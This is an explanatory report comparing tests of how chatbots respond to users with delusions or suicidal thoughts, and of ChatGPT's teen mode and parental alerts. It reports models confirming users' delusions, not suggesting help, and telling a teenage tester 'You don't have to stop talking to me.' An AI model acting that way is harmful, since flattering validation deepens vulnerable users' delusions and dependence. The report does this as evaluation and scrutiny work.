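The researcher Sam Paech published Spiral-Bench in 2025. In this test, the model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who has 30 conversations of 20 turns each with every chatbot. Another language model grades the chatbot's replies, and higher scores mean safer behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, GPT-5 scored 87 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. Claude 4 Sonnet did worse than ChatGPT-4o.

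*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the same Claude model. A clinician wrote two versions of eight stories of growing delusion, each with 12 user messages. The user states the delusion and any dangerous plan openly in one version and hides them in ordinary-sounding requests in the other. GPT-4o mini scored how far each reply confirmed the delusion, from 0 (challenges it) to 2 (agrees with it or adds to it). Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest average of the eight models, 0.26, followed by GPT-5 at 0.42. GPT-4o scored 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34.

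In *AI Induced Psychosis*, Hua (2025) also found that Claude 4 Sonnet replied well to simulated users, but concluded that the model was susceptible to the kind of character in Spiral-Bench. An excitable seeker and a frightened patient may bring out different faults, and a company that tunes its model to correct one fault may not notice the other.

The models in Au Yeung and colleagues' test did significantly worse when the user hid the delusion. In 51 of the 128 conversations, they never suggested getting help. The average confirmation score of 0.91 is less bad than it sounds, because a score of 1 covers replies that neither confirm nor deny the delusion, and clinicians sometimes give such replies on purpose in a crisis.

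Most of these tests also reach the model through an API, the connection that programmers use, rather than through the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations in which Kimi K2 played the user, and two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every turn. They found large differences between the API and the app, and the results for one API model changed between tests two months apart. The app results matter more to users than API scores, and in the app ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less.

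A single average can also hide at what point in a conversation a model goes wrong. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) gave 15 models the same 30 messages from a simulated user in the early stages of psychosis, and four evaluators read the replies. The evaluators found four patterns over the course of the conversation, each harmful in a different way.

The tests agree best on OpenAI's models, which is useful because they differ in who wrote the user's messages and who judged the replies.

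| Test | User's messages | Judge | Result for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Real logs | GPT-5.1 | Delusional replies: GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-5.4 15.6% |
| *“AI Psychosis” in Context* | A researcher in role, then fixed messages | People | GPT-4o high-risk, GPT-5.2 Instant low-risk |
| Au Yeung and colleagues | A clinician's script | GPT-4o mini | Confirmation score: GPT-4o 1.08, GPT-5 0.42 |
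| *LLM Spirals of Delusion* | Kimi K2 | Two research assistants and GPT-5 | In the app, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o |

### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI made its main claim of improvement in October 2025, after updating GPT-5. It asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages. According to OpenAI, the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in conversations about serious mental health problems, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those where users seemed emotionally dependent.

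OpenAI's automated tests suggest a far larger change, though they start from a different model, the August version of GPT-5. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies to users with possible delusions, psychosis or mania rose from 27.3% to 92.6%, which means unacceptable replies fell by about 90%. For emotional reliance, acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

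The clinicians' smaller figures are more trustworthy for two reasons. First, OpenAI built the automated tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, so the older model was bound to score badly, much as the original chatbots did in the logs. Second, OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score shows that the model has learned the company's definition of a good reply, which may not be what helps a patient. The clinicians were hired by OpenAI and are not fully independent, but they can disagree with the guides, and they often disagreed with one another.

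The August version's 27.3% also shows how much the choice of cases matters, because GPT-5 was among the safer models in Spiral-Bench and the clinician's scripts, both from the same summer. Those tests may have used a different version, though.

The same system card includes scores for abusive output. On hard prompts, acceptable replies rose only from 65.3% to 70.6% for threatening harassment and from 78.0% to 79.1% for threatening hate. OpenAI therefore greatly reduced the validation of delusions, at least on its own test, while barely reducing abusive output. Because the two sets of prompts differ in difficulty, the scores do not show that GPT-5 is more likely to threaten people than to validate delusions.

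OpenAI also said that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations. The chart with that claim covers conversations in which users ask for suicide or self-harm instructions. The claim is compatible with the later results for GPT-5.4, which never encouraged self-harm in the main test but discouraged it less often as the conversation got longer. Withholding instructions is easier than discouraging self-harm, because the request itself shows the danger.

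None of the scores above covers a model from the second half of 2026. OpenAI still publishes safety scores with its new models, but its *GPT-5.5 Instant* explains that the company runs those tests without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. In 2025 those safeguards included sending sensitive conversations to a safer model and reminding users to take breaks. OpenAI estimated that undesired replies fell by 65% to 80% in real use, but that estimate does not separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the new training. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the company's worst-performing model in most of these tests.

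### Safeguards for teenagers

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A father who tried them in the first days reported in *ChatGPT*, an article on the Greek site LiFO, that he got round them in five minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. An alert about a dangerous conversation reached him 24 hours late. This was only one person's early test, but the weakness he found by opening a new account is a lasting one, because the controls work only if the teenager agrees to them.

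In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a default mode for users under 18. It limits conversations about suicide, eating disorders, violence and sex, and parents who link their account can receive alerts. OpenAI's head of youth and families, Lauren Jonas, told NPR that the model should not role-play with teenagers, claim to be sentient or be their friend.

Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's online safety, tested the new mode and rated it an "unacceptable risk" in October. Its researchers posed as teenagers and sent more than 4,000 prompts, some before and some after the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

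Three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases before the new mode launched and 23% afterwards, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. It mentioned a medical or mental health professional in 68% of cases before and 58% after. If both versions answered each of the 201 prompts once, each drop is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. This is moderate evidence that the new mode made referrals rarer.

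Some replies improved. ChatGPT refused sexual role play and would not give a teenager a minimum number of calories. When a tester described nearly fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging, it treated the symptoms as dangerous and advised the tester to tell their mother and see a paediatrician. Tom Siegel, the project's director, said answers in a crisis were generally shorter and had more substance, according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), an NPR report.

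Validation continued in a milder form. A tester told ChatGPT that their other friends thought they talked to it too much. ChatGPT validated the tester's feelings and added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." This reply is much less dangerous than the similar ones Adam Raine's parents complain of, but it still seems to break OpenAI's rule that the model should not act as a teenager's friend.

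#### The dispute over parental alerts

The test of parental alerts is harder to interpret. Researchers linked a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No alerts arrived during those conversations. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reported that alerts came only for much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

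OpenAI replied that a link between accounts takes several hours to become active, KJZZ reported. It also said that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active, according to Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026). The alerts from the older accounts fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the software needs weeks of warning signs before it reacts, which would be a serious fault. OpenAI could probably settle this if it knew which accounts the testers had used, because it should have records of when each link became active. Even if OpenAI is right, worried parents who link an account in the evening may get no warning that night.

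The company's objection does not affect the results about crisis referrals, which depend on what ChatGPT wrote, but those results have other limits. The prompts came from adults imagining teenagers, and Common Sense Media campaigns for regulation. It also receives money from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it tests, so it has competing interests.

OpenAI says that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to Outlook India. An average gives little information about heavy users such as Adam Raine. OpenAI also said that under 2% of teenage users had spent more than three hours in a row on ChatGPT, according to Engadget, but even 1% of a million teenagers would be 10,000.

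The eight states that sued OpenAI in October argue that the new safeguards do not make ChatGPT safe enough. None of the published tests can show whether they are right, because the tests measure replies and alerts rather than what happens to teenagers.

#### Adam's Law

California passed a law named after Adam Raine in September 2026. Common Sense Media sponsored it and OpenAI endorsed it. It does not take effect until July 2027, so there is no evidence yet of what it achieves. Its requirements include crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance (checking whether a user is a minor), and Common Sense Media says ChatGPT failed its tests of all three.

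The age check may matter most, because the other protections for teenagers depend on it. In repeated tests, accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors has a similar gap. A law could require a company to close this gap, but a reliable check may mean asking every user, including adults, for proof of age.
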